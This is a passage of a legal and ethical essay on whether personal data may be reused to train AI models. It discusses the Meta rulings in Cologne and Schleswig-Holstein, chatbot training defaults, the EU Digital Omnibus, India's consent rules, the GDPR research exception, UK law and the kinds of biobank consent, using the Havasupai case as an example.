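The Higher Regional Court in Cologne, Germany, had to apply these tests in May 2025. Meta had announced that from 27 May it would train its AI models on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU and on people's exchanges with its Meta AI assistant. It had postponed a similar plan in 2024 at the Irish authority's request. The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the court for an urgent order to stop the use of the posts.

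The association argued that Meta needed consent. It said people had posted to communicate with others, sometimes many years earlier, and their posts contained health details, political opinions and information about people who had no account and could not object. It added that Meta could not easily remove the data once they were in a model. It also argued that pooling Facebook and Instagram data broke the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms combine personal data across services. Meta relied on legitimate interests. Meta said it would use only what anyone could already see, it had notified its users, and they could refuse by filling in a form or making their posts private.

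On 23 May the court refused the order. On a summary examination, it accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and had no less intrusive way of training that was equally effective. In balancing the interests, it gave weight to the public nature of the posts, the removal of direct identifiers such as names and email addresses, and the two ways of opting out. The court thought that people who had posted before Meta announced its plans in 2024 could not have expected the training, but this did not change the outcome. It found no forbidden combination of data, since Meta was not matching individual users across the two services. It reasoned from the search engine ruling that, for sensitive details about third parties, the ban takes effect only when the person asks for removal.

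The decision matters, but less than Meta's supporters suggested, because it came from a national court in urgent proceedings, with no reference to the Court of Justice. Its weakest part is the treatment of old posts. If a company can use posts in ways people could not have expected as long as it lets them object, the burden of objecting falls on the people affected, including those who have forgotten their accounts and those whom others wrote about. The court's reading of the search engine ruling is also more generous to developers than the EDPB's 2026 draft, under which they would have to keep sensitive data out from the start, not merely respond to requests.

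In August 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein rejected a similar application by SOMI, a Dutch foundation, because SOMI had waited too long for the matter to be urgent. The court did not rule on whether the training was lawful. Neither case helps a company much if it wants to train on private conversations, because it cannot argue that anyone could already see the data.

### What AI companies do with conversations

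By late 2025 the main providers of consumer chatbots were training on users' conversations unless the user took steps to prevent it. Their own policy pages described these arrangements:

| Company | Default for adult consumers | How to refuse | Details |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | On | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | Temporary chats excluded |
| Anthropic (Claude) | User asked to choose, with the switch set to on | Turn off the switch in privacy settings | Chats kept for up to five years if on, generally 30 days if off |
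| Google (Gemini) | On | Turn off "Keep Activity" | Also stops Gemini from saving the user's chat history; chats that reviewers have seen kept for up to three years |
| Meta (Meta AI in the EU) | On | Submit an objection form | No reason needed |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google treated business customers differently and by default did not train on their data. So the companies could evidently sell a working chatbot without training on its users' conversations. This weakens any claim that training is part of providing the service, though it doesn't prove that consumer conversations are unnecessary for improving the models.

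Anthropic's arrangement is the most informative about purpose because the company changed its position in public. Until August 2025, it had generally not trained on consumer chats. It then asked existing users to decide by an October deadline whether to allow it, and applied the new terms only to chats they started or resumed after accepting. This largely avoided the compatibility question for old chats, except those that users resumed. If Ilse had accepted the terms and then reopened last spring's conversation about seizures to ask one more question, her old messages would have come under the new terms too.

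A switch that is on by default is an opt-out, which can serve as a safeguard in the legitimate interests test. Since the Planet49 ruling, however, it cannot count as consent, let alone the explicit consent usually required for health data. None of these four arrangements gives a company an obvious exception for Ilse's questions about seizures.

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission tried to remove some of this uncertainty with its Digital Omnibus proposal in November 2025. A new Article 88c of the GDPR would have confirmed that legitimate interests could be a legal basis for developing and operating AI, unless people's rights overrode those interests or another law required consent. Developers would have had to limit the data they used, guard against leaks from the model, tell people more and give them an unconditional right to object. A new Article 9(2)(k) would have added an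 exception for special category data left in AI training sets and models. Developers would still have had to try to keep such data out and remove any they found. If removal took disproportionate effort, they would have had to stop the data from appearing in outputs or reaching others.

In a joint opinion in February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, objected to the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data. But they favoured the provision on legitimate interests for AI as long as it came with safeguards, according to Agence Europe (2026), a Brussels news service.

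The member states were harder to persuade. On 20 February the presidency of the Council of the EU circulated a first rewrite, the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). The digital rights network EDRi welcomed it in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) because it appeared to drop the new definitions of personal data and scientific research. A second rewrite, dated 15 April, opposed Article 88c outright. Agence Europe's headline, *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, proved premature. By June, much of what remained of the reforms had moved into recitals and future EDPB guidance, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). In IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026), industry groups protested that a recital alone on legitimate interests would leave businesses uncertain and national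 authorities free to disagree.

The article returned in September as Article 88bis, with the same central idea, in a leaked text from Ireland, which had taken over the presidency. In *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), ETUCE, the European federation of education unions, urged governments to reject it because it feared for the data of students and teachers. The privacy activist Max Schrems warned in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) that AI companies would be free to use everything people had ever entered into digital systems. The member states nevertheless included Article 88bis in the position they agreed on 21 October. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position as a whole. KIberblick reported that Germany's main complaint was that the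 position protected trade secrets too weakly.

Commentators disagree about how much Article 88bis would change. noyb, the group that Schrems founded, calls it "digital expropriation" in its statement *AI* (2026). It argues that AI companies' interests would generally prevail, even over those of people who were never their customers, and that the article's safeguards merely repeat existing duties. According to KIberblick, which reads the article more narrowly, the balancing test stays because it is part of legitimate interests, and the right to object would apply to all AI processing whatever the lawful basis. Sensitive data could be present only incidentally, and a company that found any would have to delete them or, if that was technically impossible, keep them out of outputs and away from third parties.

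KIberblick's reading is closer to the described text, but noyb raises a valid concern about safeguards. The Commission would have let people object unconditionally, whereas the member states refer to the existing right in Article 21, under which people generally need personal grounds and a company can sometimes override their objection. An article naming AI development as a legitimate interest would also make it harder for a regulator to find that interest weak in the balancing step.

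The article would settle less about Ilse's older messages than either side implies. It concerns lawful basis, and these accounts of it do not indicate that it makes training compatible with the original purpose of answering her questions. An exception for incidental data also does not obviously fit a service that people regularly consult about medical worries. The company's lawyers would surely argue that people should expect a use named in the GDPR itself, and a court might agree.

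The European Parliament acts next, but its camps were still far apart in early October, according to Stroebele Romero (2026) in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. Members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that scores them on privacy. Opposition extends beyond campaigners. In a survey of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish financial services, 64% opposed letting organisations develop and operate AI with personal data without obtaining consent, according to Kitson (2026) in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*. The survey was small and covered one profession in one country, but the respondents' employers might benefit from the change.

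### India's closed list

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has no general ground of legitimate interests and no test of compatible use. An organisation needs consent for a specified purpose unless its use appears on a closed list in section 7, which does not include training a commercial model. The list covers data that a person volunteers for a specified purpose without objecting, state benefits and functions, legal duties and court orders, medical emergencies, epidemics, disasters, and certain employment purposes.

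Under this law the chatbot company could not weigh its interests against Ilse's. It could use her messages to answer her, because she volunteered them for that purpose, but it could train on them only if she agreed by a clear affirmative action. The default settings of late 2025 would not be enough. A closed list is easier to apply than five unweighted factors, and companies cannot expand it through their own assessments. But a harmless and valuable use that is not on the list needs consent or new legislation, and companies may respond with more consent requests, which people click through.

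The Act does not, however, apply to personal data that people have themselves made public, so it would not cover most of the posts at issue in Cologne. A blogger in Mumbai therefore has less protection against scraping than one in Ghent, although a chatbot user in Mumbai has, on paper, more protection than Ilse. Under rules published in November 2025, most of the Act's duties were due to take effect only in May 2027.

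Both laws start from the moment of collection. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) argue in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a book centred on Indian law, that information passes through seven states as a system works on it. The first is collected and the last is acted upon, with inferred and remembered among those in between, and each state needs its legal basis considered again. India's list clearly covers collection, but it has no obvious entry for a fact about Ilse that a model infers from messages she volunteered for another purpose.

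### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offers a different way to judge reuse. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and the book *Privacy in Context* (2010), she argues that privacy is the appropriate flow of information, rather than secrecy or control over information, and that what is appropriate depends on the norms of the setting. Each flow has a sender, a recipient, a person the information is about, a type of information, and terms on which it passes, such as in confidence or in exchange for payment. A patient can properly tell a doctor their symptoms, and the doctor can pass them on to a specialist, but passing them to the patient's employer would break the norm because of who receives them.

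For Nissenbaum, a new flow of information that breaks a norm is suspect but may still be justified. She then considers who gains and loses from it, how it affects values such as fairness and freedom, and whether it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old flow did. Medicine exists to make people well, so sharing patients' symptoms with researchers might be justified where sharing them with advertisers is not.

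Nissenbaum's test handles public posts better than the Cologne court did, which gave weight to the fact that anyone could see them. Under her test, visibility doesn't settle whether a flow of information is appropriate. Someone who posts about a sick child on an open page is addressing friends and neighbours, and a company that copies the post into a training set changes who receives the information and on what terms. Because norms are standards for judging behaviour rather than predictions of it, a company also can't make a flow appropriate by announcing it or by continuing until people get used to it.

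Her test is harder to apply to chatbots, which are too new to have settled norms. Ilse's conversation about seizures could be compared to talking to a doctor, searching the web, writing a diary or ringing customer support, and each of these has its own norms. Relying on established norms can also protect bad conventions, which is one reason the test has a second stage. And training may not involve a flow of information as the test defines it. If the company already holds the messages and the finished model never reveals them, no new recipient has learned anything about Ilse. But the terms have changed, because she wrote to get an answer and the company is now using what she wrote to build something it sells.

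Contextual integrity would be unworkable as a replacement for Article 6(4), because nobody has the authority to declare the norms. It is more useful for interpreting the second factor. If a regulator asked what Ilse was entitled to expect from a service she consulted about her health, rather than what a well-informed user would by now predict, companies could not lower the standard simply by changing their defaults.

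## The exception for scientific research

Under Article 5(1)(b), later use for scientific research counts as compatible with the original purpose, whatever that purpose was. A controller may therefore be able to rely on this exception even if its new use would fail the five-factor test. The hospital in Ghent, for example, can let researchers study Ilse's EEG without showing that their study is closely related to her diagnosis. The GDPR does not define scientific research, and AI companies have an interest in how far the exception reaches because they employ many scientists and call much of their work research.

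Lawmakers had practical reasons for treating research differently. Researchers often think of a question years after someone else recorded the data that could answer it. They also usually want to learn about people in general, so a study of ten thousand EEGs may improve the diagnosis of epilepsy without leading to any decision about the individual patients.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) explain how to tell genuine research from other work. The board, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, adopted the text on 15 April for public consultation. The consultation closed on 25 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on guidelines*. No final version appears to have been published by early December.

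### What the presumption covers

The presumption removes only the compatibility test, so the controller still needs a lawful basis. The EDPB thinks the controller can often keep its original basis if that was a public task or legitimate interests. In the balancing test for legitimate interests, the social value of research carries significant weight. A controller that first relied on consent or a legal obligation will often need a new basis, because the research may go beyond what the person agreed to or the law required.

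Using health data also requires an exception under Article 9, which a national law on research can provide. Member states may add their own conditions. Article 89 requires safeguards as well. Researchers should use anonymous data if that is good enough for the study, and pseudonymised data otherwise. They may use directly identifying data only where strictly necessary. Depending on the risk, they may also need ethical oversight or a secure system that lets them analyse the data but not download it.

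The presumption also applies when one organisation gives data to another. If the hospital gives Ilse's EEG to a company for the company's own scientific research, neither has to run the compatibility test, which would compare the company's project with her care. The project must really be research, and the other conditions must still be met.

### Six signs of genuine research

The EDPB lists six factors:

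1. **Method.** The researchers work systematically, usually by testing a hypothesis. Exploratory work may have a stated objective instead.
2. **Ethics.** They follow the ethical standards of their field, which include respect for participants' autonomy and some form of oversight.
3. **Verifiability and transparency.** Other people can criticise the methods, data and conclusions, normally through peer review. The researchers share their results, within legitimate limits such as trade secrets.
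4. **Autonomy and independence.** Qualified researchers choose their own questions and methods, without undue pressure, and are free to publish.
5. **Objective.** The work aims to add to society's general knowledge and wellbeing, though it may serve commercial interests too.
6. **Contribution.** The work could add to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in new ways.

If a project meets all six factors, authorities can presume that it is scientific research. Otherwise, the controller has to justify calling it that, which gets harder with each missing factor.

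Four invented projects show how the factors work:

- **University study.** Neuroscientists combine brain scans and EEGs from several hospitals, including Ilse's, to look for early signs of epilepsy. An ethics committee has approved their plan, and they will publish the results.
- **Disease model.** A pharmaceutical company trains a model on patients' records to predict how epilepsy progresses, so that it can choose targets for new drugs. Its own scientists do the work and an outside ethics committee reviews it. The company will publish its methods and test results but keep the weights.
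- **Pretraining run.** A frontier lab, meaning a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models, trains its next flagship on web text and users' conversations. No ethics committee reviews the run. The lab will sell access to the model and publish a report on its abilities, but not the training data or a full account of the method.
- **Safety study.** Researchers at the same lab analyse conversations to find out when its chatbot gives dangerous answers to people who are ill or distressed. They publish a paper with enough detail for others to repeat the analysis on another chatbot.

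| Factor | University study | Disease model | Pretraining run | Safety study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Method | Passes | Passes | Arguable | Passes |
| Ethics | Passes | Passes | Probably fails | Arguable |
| Verifiability and transparency | Passes | Arguable | Fails | Probably passes |
| Autonomy and independence | Passes | Arguable | Probably fails | Arguable |
| Objective | Passes | Probably passes | Probably fails | Passes |
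| Contribution | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The university study clearly qualifies as scientific research, but not because a university runs it. It would fail the independence criterion if a sponsor could stop the team from publishing an unwelcome result.

The disease model resembles one of the EDPB's examples, a drug company's clinical trial for a rare disease. The EDPB accepts the trial as research because it also aims to advance knowledge of the disease, qualified researchers run it under a plan reviewed by an ethics committee, and the results will appear in a journal. The disease model is a little weaker on transparency. Trade secrets are a legitimate reason to limit disclosure, but outsiders who cannot run the model cannot check its accuracy. The company could fix this by letting independent scientists test it.

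The pretraining run has a stronger claim to be scientific research than the table may suggest. Engineers test ideas on small models, predict how a large one will perform and check the prediction, which is a systematic method. The final run, however, is closer to manufacturing what those experiments designed. As for the objective, the EDPB asks for a contribution to general knowledge as well as wellbeing. The lab would argue that a better model benefits everyone who uses it, but a good washing machine also improves people's lives, and manufacturing it is not research. A lab that keeps its data and methods secret also contributes much less knowledge than its model's abilities would suggest.

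The EDPB's closest example to the safety study is a start-up that investigates bias in generative AI. That project has a university partner, outside funding, approval from the university's ethics board and a peer-reviewed paper. An in-house study may have none of these, and the lab's managers may decide which findings are published. The EDPB does not require a university partner, and the lab could probably justify calling the study scientific research if it let its researchers publish freely and arranged an independent ethics review. It would still need an Article 9 exception before using Ilse's messages about seizures.

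The EDPB extends the exception to supporting work, such as filtering and labelling data, only if that work has a clear research objective of its own. A small model that a lab trains solely to study memorisation could meet this condition. Later publishing safety papers about a flagship model does not bring its pretraining within the exception if the lab would have trained and sold the model anyway.

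### The dispute over commercial AI development

The best argument for AI companies is in Recital 159 of the GDPR, which says scientific research should be interpreted broadly to include "technological development and demonstration", applied research and privately funded research. Pretraining is technological development, and private investors pay for it.

The EDPB accepts the broad reading and agrees that research may be conducted for profit, but it repeats its earlier position that the concept "may not be stretched beyond its common meaning". In its example of work outside that meaning, a retailer's marketing staff analyse customers' purchases to plan its marketing, nobody outside the company sees the results, and the only aim is commercial.

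Recital 159 allows technological development to count as scientific research, but it doesn't establish that all of it does. If all of it did, almost any company that built software from customer data could skip the compatibility test, and Article 6(4) would rarely apply to the technology industry. The pretraining run falls between the start-up and the retailer, but on the facts given here it is closer to the retailer, mainly because outsiders can check so little of it.

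A lab that published its model's weights, its methods and a full description of its data would be much more transparent. But publishing the weights would let strangers search the model for memorised personal data, and the EDPB wants researchers to share results without infringing people's privacy. A lab could also release a paper with little substance alongside every product and call the whole project research, so authorities would have to judge whether the paper reported something other scientists could use.

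Brain researchers face a similar tension, because other teams can check a brain-imaging result much more easily if they have the scans, but a detailed scan of someone's head is hard to make anonymous. Sant, Bajada and colleagues, who work in law, physiology and neurobiology, answered the consultation in *Response to the Public Consultation on the EDPB Guidelines 1/2026*.

Industry had reasons to want guidance too. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank funded by companies, welcomed the EDPB's contribution to legal certainty (CIPL, 2026). It complained of "persistent fragmentation in national interpretation" and stressed that commercial organisations also process personal data for research. The complaint is fair, since a company running one study in five countries may get five answers about whether it is research. But clearer guidance won't necessarily be more permissive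 for AI developers, because the six factors as drafted would count against most large pretraining runs.

### The Digital Omnibus definition

Wyber (2026) writes in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* that no EU law defines research in its operative provisions. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would add a definition covering "any research which can also support innovation", such as technological development and demonstration. The research would have to add to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in new ways, aim to benefit society's knowledge and wellbeing, and follow the ethical standards of its field. It could also serve a commercial interest.

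This wording has equivalents for the EDPB's factors of ethics, objective and contribution, but not for a systematic method, checkable results or independence, so the pretraining run would have had a much better chance of qualifying under it. Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* reports that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor nevertheless supported the idea of a common definition. They also supported stating explicitly that researchers need not apply Article 6(4). However, they recommended that lawmakers clarify the definition, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

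The member states appeared to have dropped the definition in February 2026, but it reappeared in June. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a presidency note of 11 June, lists "a common definition of scientific research" among the proposed simplifications. Eleven days later the presidency sent the member states' ambassadors a draft negotiating mandate, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Under this draft, scientific research had to be autonomous and independent, aim to add to society's general knowledge and wellbeing, generate or complement scientific knowledge, follow a systematic method and ethical standards, and produce verifiable and transparent results.

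That list includes all six of the EDPB's factors, so a definition meant to widen the concept ended up close to the regulators' own test. It may be stricter, because each element of a legal definition is normally a requirement, whereas under the guidelines a project that lacks a factor can still qualify if the controller justifies it. A recital in the draft softens this by describing several of the elements as things to take into account. It also confirms that companies can do research and use the results commercially.

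The draft's rewording of Article 5(1)(b) changes little, because the EDPB already interprets the current text as exempting researchers from the compatibility test. A less noticed change to Article 13 could affect Ilse more. A controller that reused its own data for research would not have to inform each person if doing so would be impossible, require disproportionate effort or seriously impair the research. It would still have to protect people in other ways, including by making the information public. If the chatbot company's safety study qualified, Ilse might learn of it only from the company's website.

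Governments did not approve the mandate in June. *Digital Omnibus*, an account by the industry association AAVIT, reports that Germany and seven other countries asked for more time. The definition of research seems to have survived in the position governments agreed in October. Science Europe, an association of research funders and institutes, welcomed the progress in the Council's mandate in its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* of 27 November, and asked for further amendments to the definition. It wants lawmakers to define research by its nature and methods, not by its expected contribution to innovation, and to make room for basic, exploratory and reproducibility research. Reproducibility research shows why the criterion matters, since a team that repeats an old experiment may find nothing new even though science depends on such work.

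The European Parliament is much further from agreement. Its two lead negotiators, Aura Salla of the centre-right European People's Party and Marina Kaljurand of the Socialists and Democrats, kept most of the Commission's definition in their joint draft of June 2026. They then tabled opposing definitions, according to Wyber. Salla's follows the OECD's template for research and development, while Kaljurand's removes the sentence on commercial interests and limits research to autonomous work in the public interest. Several other amendments would confirm that developing, training and testing AI can be scientific research if it meets the general conditions. Amendments from the far left and far right would exclude AI development altogether.

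Wyber, who writes for a group representing researchers, universities and libraries, finds an exclusion hard to reconcile with the Commission's efforts to recruit AI scientists to Europe. This is a good objection to a blanket exclusion, which would apply to the university study as soon as its researchers trained a model on the scans, but a weak argument for treating all AI training as research. Europe can welcome AI scientists and still require their employers to show that a product is compatible with the purpose for which someone else collected the data.

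### The United Kingdom's broader rule

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has already amended the country's version of the GDPR to cover "any research that can reasonably be described as scientific", whether it is publicly or privately funded, commercial or non-commercial. Technological development counts too if it meets the same test. The Act has no list like the EDPB's, so a British company does not have to show that its researchers are independent or that it will publish anything. The disease model would easily qualify. The pretraining run might well qualify too, since a lab could reasonably describe at least parts of it as scientific.

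Members of the House of Lords voted in January 2025 to require that the research be in the public interest, partly because they feared that AI companies would use the definition of scientific research to train models on people's data. The House of Commons removed the requirement. It remains only for public health studies.

The Act's rules on reuse are in some respects stricter than its definition of research suggests. It treats research as compatible with the original purpose unless the controller collected the data on the basis of consent, in which case the controller generally has to ask for consent again. Controllers also cannot rely on the research provisions for work that is likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress, or that leads to decisions about particular people, except in approved medical research. The Act also states that a compatible use is not lawful merely because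 it is compatible, a point that Recital 50 leaves unclear in the EU.

### When a research model becomes a product

Suppose the university study produces a model that detects early epilepsy. The university then licenses it to a company that wants to sell it to hospitals and, later, to a maker of consumer headsets.

The presumption does not cover the commercial step. The EDPB requires the compatibility test whenever someone reuses research data for a purpose other than research (archiving in the public interest and statistics have their own presumption). To train a commercial version on the original scans and EEGs, the company must pass the test and find both a lawful basis and a new exception for health data, since a national law that permits research will not normally permit product development. The reason Ilse's neurologist ordered her EEG has a fair link to a seizure detector for hospitals,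 but almost none to a headset that estimates whether office workers are paying attention.

The result may differ in Britain. Under the UK Act, a controller compares a new use with the purpose for which that controller collected the data, even if it got them from another organisation. A company that first obtained the recordings for research would therefore compare its product with that research, not with a patient's care. This makes compatibility easier to show, and each transfer between organisations could move the purpose used for comparison further from what the patient knew.

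The company may not need the recordings, however, because it can take the weights instead. Unless the weights contain recoverable personal data, purpose limitation does not apply to the handover. The research exception would then have allowed the training, and the company could release its product without any further check. Critics call this data laundering. The EDPB's example of a research institute that studies a dialect shows how naturally it can happen. The institute collects social media posts for its study, then reuses them to build an app that helps people spell the dialect, so that it can research how their writing improves. The presumption covers this reuse because the app serves another research project. If the institute later decided to sell the app, it would already have finished using the posts.

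Authorities can do something about this by looking at what the controller intended when it trained the model. The EDPB accepts that a controller may have several purposes at once, and that research may serve commercial interests. But the presumption applies only to the research. If the university had signed a licence with the company before the training began, or the business plan already contained sales forecasts, building a product was one of the purposes from the start and needed its own compatibility test at that point. Cases are difficult when the researchers honestly had no such plan and someone later saw a market.

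The company pretraining the brain foundation model already expects customers to adapt the model, so it is not one of those cases. It cannot classify the training as research now and leave the compatibility test until its first sale. A hospital that receives the company's request for EEGs should ask to see the product plan as well as the research plan.

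## What biobank donors consent to

The research exception can let a controller reuse people's data without asking them. Biobanks usually ask donors for consent, but only once, and often years before anyone has planned the studies. The form Ilse signed ten years ago covers future health research approved by an ethics committee.

Suppose the developer that has applied for Ilse's file wants its disease-prediction model to be general-purpose, so that customers could adapt it to anything from finding patients for drug trials to pricing life insurance. Whether Ilse has agreed to this depends on the kind of consent she gave.

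### Six kinds of consent

Medical researchers traditionally asked for specific consent. A volunteer in a drug trial learned about its aims, methods and risks and agreed only to that trial. This works badly for a biobank, where researchers may use the same samples in dozens or even hundreds of new projects a year, as Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues (2019) point out in *Broad consent for biobanks is best*. Writing to every donor before each project would be expensive, and some donors will have moved or died. Bioethicists have proposed several alternatives, which Wiertz and Boldt (2022) compare in *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments*.

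| Model | What the donor knows | What the donor authorises | Who decides later | If an unforeseen use appears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specific | One study's aims, methods and risks | That study | The donor | Researchers must ask again |
| Blanket | That others may use the material | Any use | Whoever holds the material | The consent already covers it |
| Broad | The area of research, general risks and safeguards | Future studies in that area | The biobank, usually with an ethics committee | The biobank judges whether it fits and asks again if not |
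| Tiered | A list of categories, such as cancer research or sharing with companies | The categories the donor ticks | The biobank, within those categories | The biobank must find a category for it or ask again |
| Dynamic | Each study as researchers propose it | The studies the donor accepts | The donor, usually through an online account | The donor gets a new request |
| Meta-consent | The different ways the biobank could ask | A form of consent for each type of research or data | The donor or the biobank, depending on the donor's settings | The settings determine whether the biobank asks |

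Biobanks and researchers use these labels inconsistently. Wiertz and Boldt found no common standard for how much detail broad consent needs, so one biobank's broad consent may be close to another's blanket consent. Some writers also use "dynamic consent" to mean only the online platform, which a biobank could also use to collect broad consent.

Both the developer and an insurer could get Ilse's file under blanket consent. If consent were specific, the developer would have to write to her, because any consent she gave ten years ago was for a different study. She actually gave broad consent, so the answer is less clear. Predicting disease is plausibly health research and pricing life insurance is not, but the developer is only asking to train a model that somebody else might use for pricing.

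If the form had been tiered, Ilse might have ticked cancer and heart disease and left psychiatric illness blank. Training a model on her whole file to predict every disease would not fit those choices, so the biobank would have to leave her out or remove parts of her file. Under dynamic consent, she would receive a message about the project and could accept or decline. Under meta-consent, the outcome would depend on her earlier settings. For example, she might have given broad consent to university studies but asked to see every request from a company.

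Even if Ilse learned from a specific request exactly who would train the model and on which parts of her file, she might still not know what people would use the model for. She would then be giving broad consent to its later uses. Asking donors more often does not solve this problem, because the developer doesn't know what those uses will be either.

### The Havasupai samples

In 1990 researchers from Arizona State University began taking blood from members of the Havasupai, a tribe that lives in the Grand Canyon and has high rates of diabetes. The donors understood that the research was about diabetes, but the consent form described a study of "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the migration of the tribe's ancestors, and the migration research contradicted the tribe's belief that it originated in the canyon.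 A member of the tribe found out in 2003 when she attended a doctoral student's presentation at the university. The tribe sued, and in 2010 the university's governing board agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members and return the remaining samples. No court ruled on whether the consent form covered the later research.

Bioethicists treat this as the standard example of research that went beyond what donors expected. A lawyer could have defended the schizophrenia study on the form's wording, since schizophrenia is arguably a behavioural or medical disorder, but the migration research is much harder to defend on that basis. The donors objected to both because they had relied on what they thought the project was for.

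The Seattle Principles, published in March as *International Ethical Principles for Banking and Secondary Research Use of Human Biospecimens* (Barnes, Bledsoe and colleagues, 2026), also cite the case as one reason for openness. They recommend that researchers consider consulting representatives of communities with a history of social harm, as well as asking each donor. Individual consent could not have prevented all of the harm to the Havasupai, because findings about inbreeding or ancestry also affect members who never gave blood. Training a model can similarly affect people whose data it doesn't use. If Ilse refuses, the developer loses one file out of several hundred thousand, and the finished model still makes predictions about people like her.

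### Can consent be informed if nobody knows the use?

The main philosophical argument against broad consent has three premises:

1. Consent is valid only if the person is adequately informed.
2. Donors are adequately informed only if they know how researchers will use their material.
3. When donors join a biobank, nobody knows most of the later uses.

If all three are true, broad consent is not valid, and a biobank would have to refuse it even from a donor who had thought carefully and wanted to give it. Bruns and Winkler (2024) point this out in *Dynamic consent* and consider it a strange way to respect the donor's autonomy.

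Defenders of broad consent reject the second premise. In *The ethics of biobanking*, Manson (2019) argues that all consent is to types of action, carried out by types of people. If a researcher leaves a clinical trial and a colleague takes over, nobody thinks the volunteers must consent again. On his view, broad consent differs only in covering wider types. Mats Hansson adds in *Ethics and biobanks* that people are sufficiently informed if they know everything relevant to their choice. If many studies carry the same risks, a general description of those risks may be enough.

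Mikkelsen and colleagues explain that biobank studies carry similar risks because the physical risk is mostly over once the biobank has the blood. The remaining danger is that personal information will leak, which depends more on how the biobank stores and shares data than on which disease a team is studying. Wiertz and Boldt reply that self-determination is about more than avoiding harm, since people may also want to decide which research they support. Mikkelsen and colleagues recognise that research can violate donors' values, but would protect those values mainly through ethical review and regular communication.

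The argument that the risks are similar is weaker when the data is used to train a general-purpose model. An ordinary epilepsy study produces a paper that reports averages, but a model might memorise part of a donor's file and then be copied from the biobank's secure system to customers' computers. A description of risk that was adequate for the epilepsy study would omit this possibility.

In *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics* (2007), Manson and O'Neill argue that people use consent to waive particular rights, prohibitions and obligations in a controlled way. A surgeon who cuts someone open would normally be committing assault, but the patient's consent waives that prohibition for one operation only. On this account, consent can never be fully specific, and more specific consent is not always better, but the patient does need to understand which protections they are giving up.

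When Ilse signed the form, she waived the biobank's duty to keep her file from people doing approved health research. She did not waive its duty to keep the file from insurers, and she did not give permission for commercial products, which the form doesn't mention. Treating her consent as a waiver is clearer than arguing about how informed she was. But it does not settle whether a company training a disease model is doing "health research", because it explains what a waiver does, not how to interpret a vague one.

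### Control and governance

Another objection is that broad consent takes away donors' control. The Canadian legal scholar Timothy Caulfield and others argue that donors have a continuing right to control their samples and health information, and that broad consent gives them no meaningful way to exercise it. Manson accepts that donors have this right and that project-by-project consent would give them more control, but he denies that a biobank wrongs anyone by offering less. Someone who lends a camera to a friend going on a remote hike knows she can't change the terms until the friend returns, but she has exercised her right to control the camera by choosing to lend it on those terms.

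This works for a weekend loan, but biobanks keep files for decades. In *The 'Expiry Problem' of broad consent for biobank research* (2020), the bioethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that broad consent expires as methods, purposes, types of data and governance change. After ten years, a biobank may want to use a donor's files in ways that weren't possible when she consented.

The time since collection can also affect whether people think the original consent is still sufficient. Ikhane, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026) found this in *When does broad consent expire?*, a study of a community in Ibadan, Nigeria, whose members had given samples to an international genetics project. They interviewed six community advisers and five bioethicists and held two focus groups with 20 residents about using old samples in stem cell research. The study was small, and stem cells raise concerns of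 their own, but it suggests that consent can weaken with age even if nobody withdraws it.

Many defenders describe broad consent as consent to a system of governance. On this view, donors judge a biobank with stated aims, access rules and an ethics committee, and authorise it to judge individual studies for them. Mikkelsen and colleagues think broad consent is the best model provided it is also "deep", with strong ethical review and continuing contact with donors.

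This is a good defence of broad consent for ordinary research, but general-purpose models undermine it. Researchers who finish an epilepsy study must return to the biobank before starting another. A developer that leaves with a trained model may never need to return, and a customer could adapt the model to price insurance using the weights, without Ilse's file. The committee would therefore have to approve all the later uses at once, before anyone knew what they were, which is the problem broad consent was supposed to spare donors. The biobank could avoid this by keeping the model inside its own secure system, though many developers would probably refuse those terms.

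### Asking about each study

Supporters of dynamic consent want donors to make these decisions themselves. They argue that donors would be better informed and have more control. An online account could tell Ilse about each study and let her accept or refuse it, at much less cost than posting forms.

Bruns and Winkler reject both arguments. They point out that a biobank with broad consent can also tell donors about every study, and a donor who dislikes one can withdraw. So a duty to inform donors does not imply a duty to ask their permission each time. That is correct, but leaving the biobank altogether is a drastic way to object to one project, and withdrawal may come too late if a developer has already trained a model on the donor's data.

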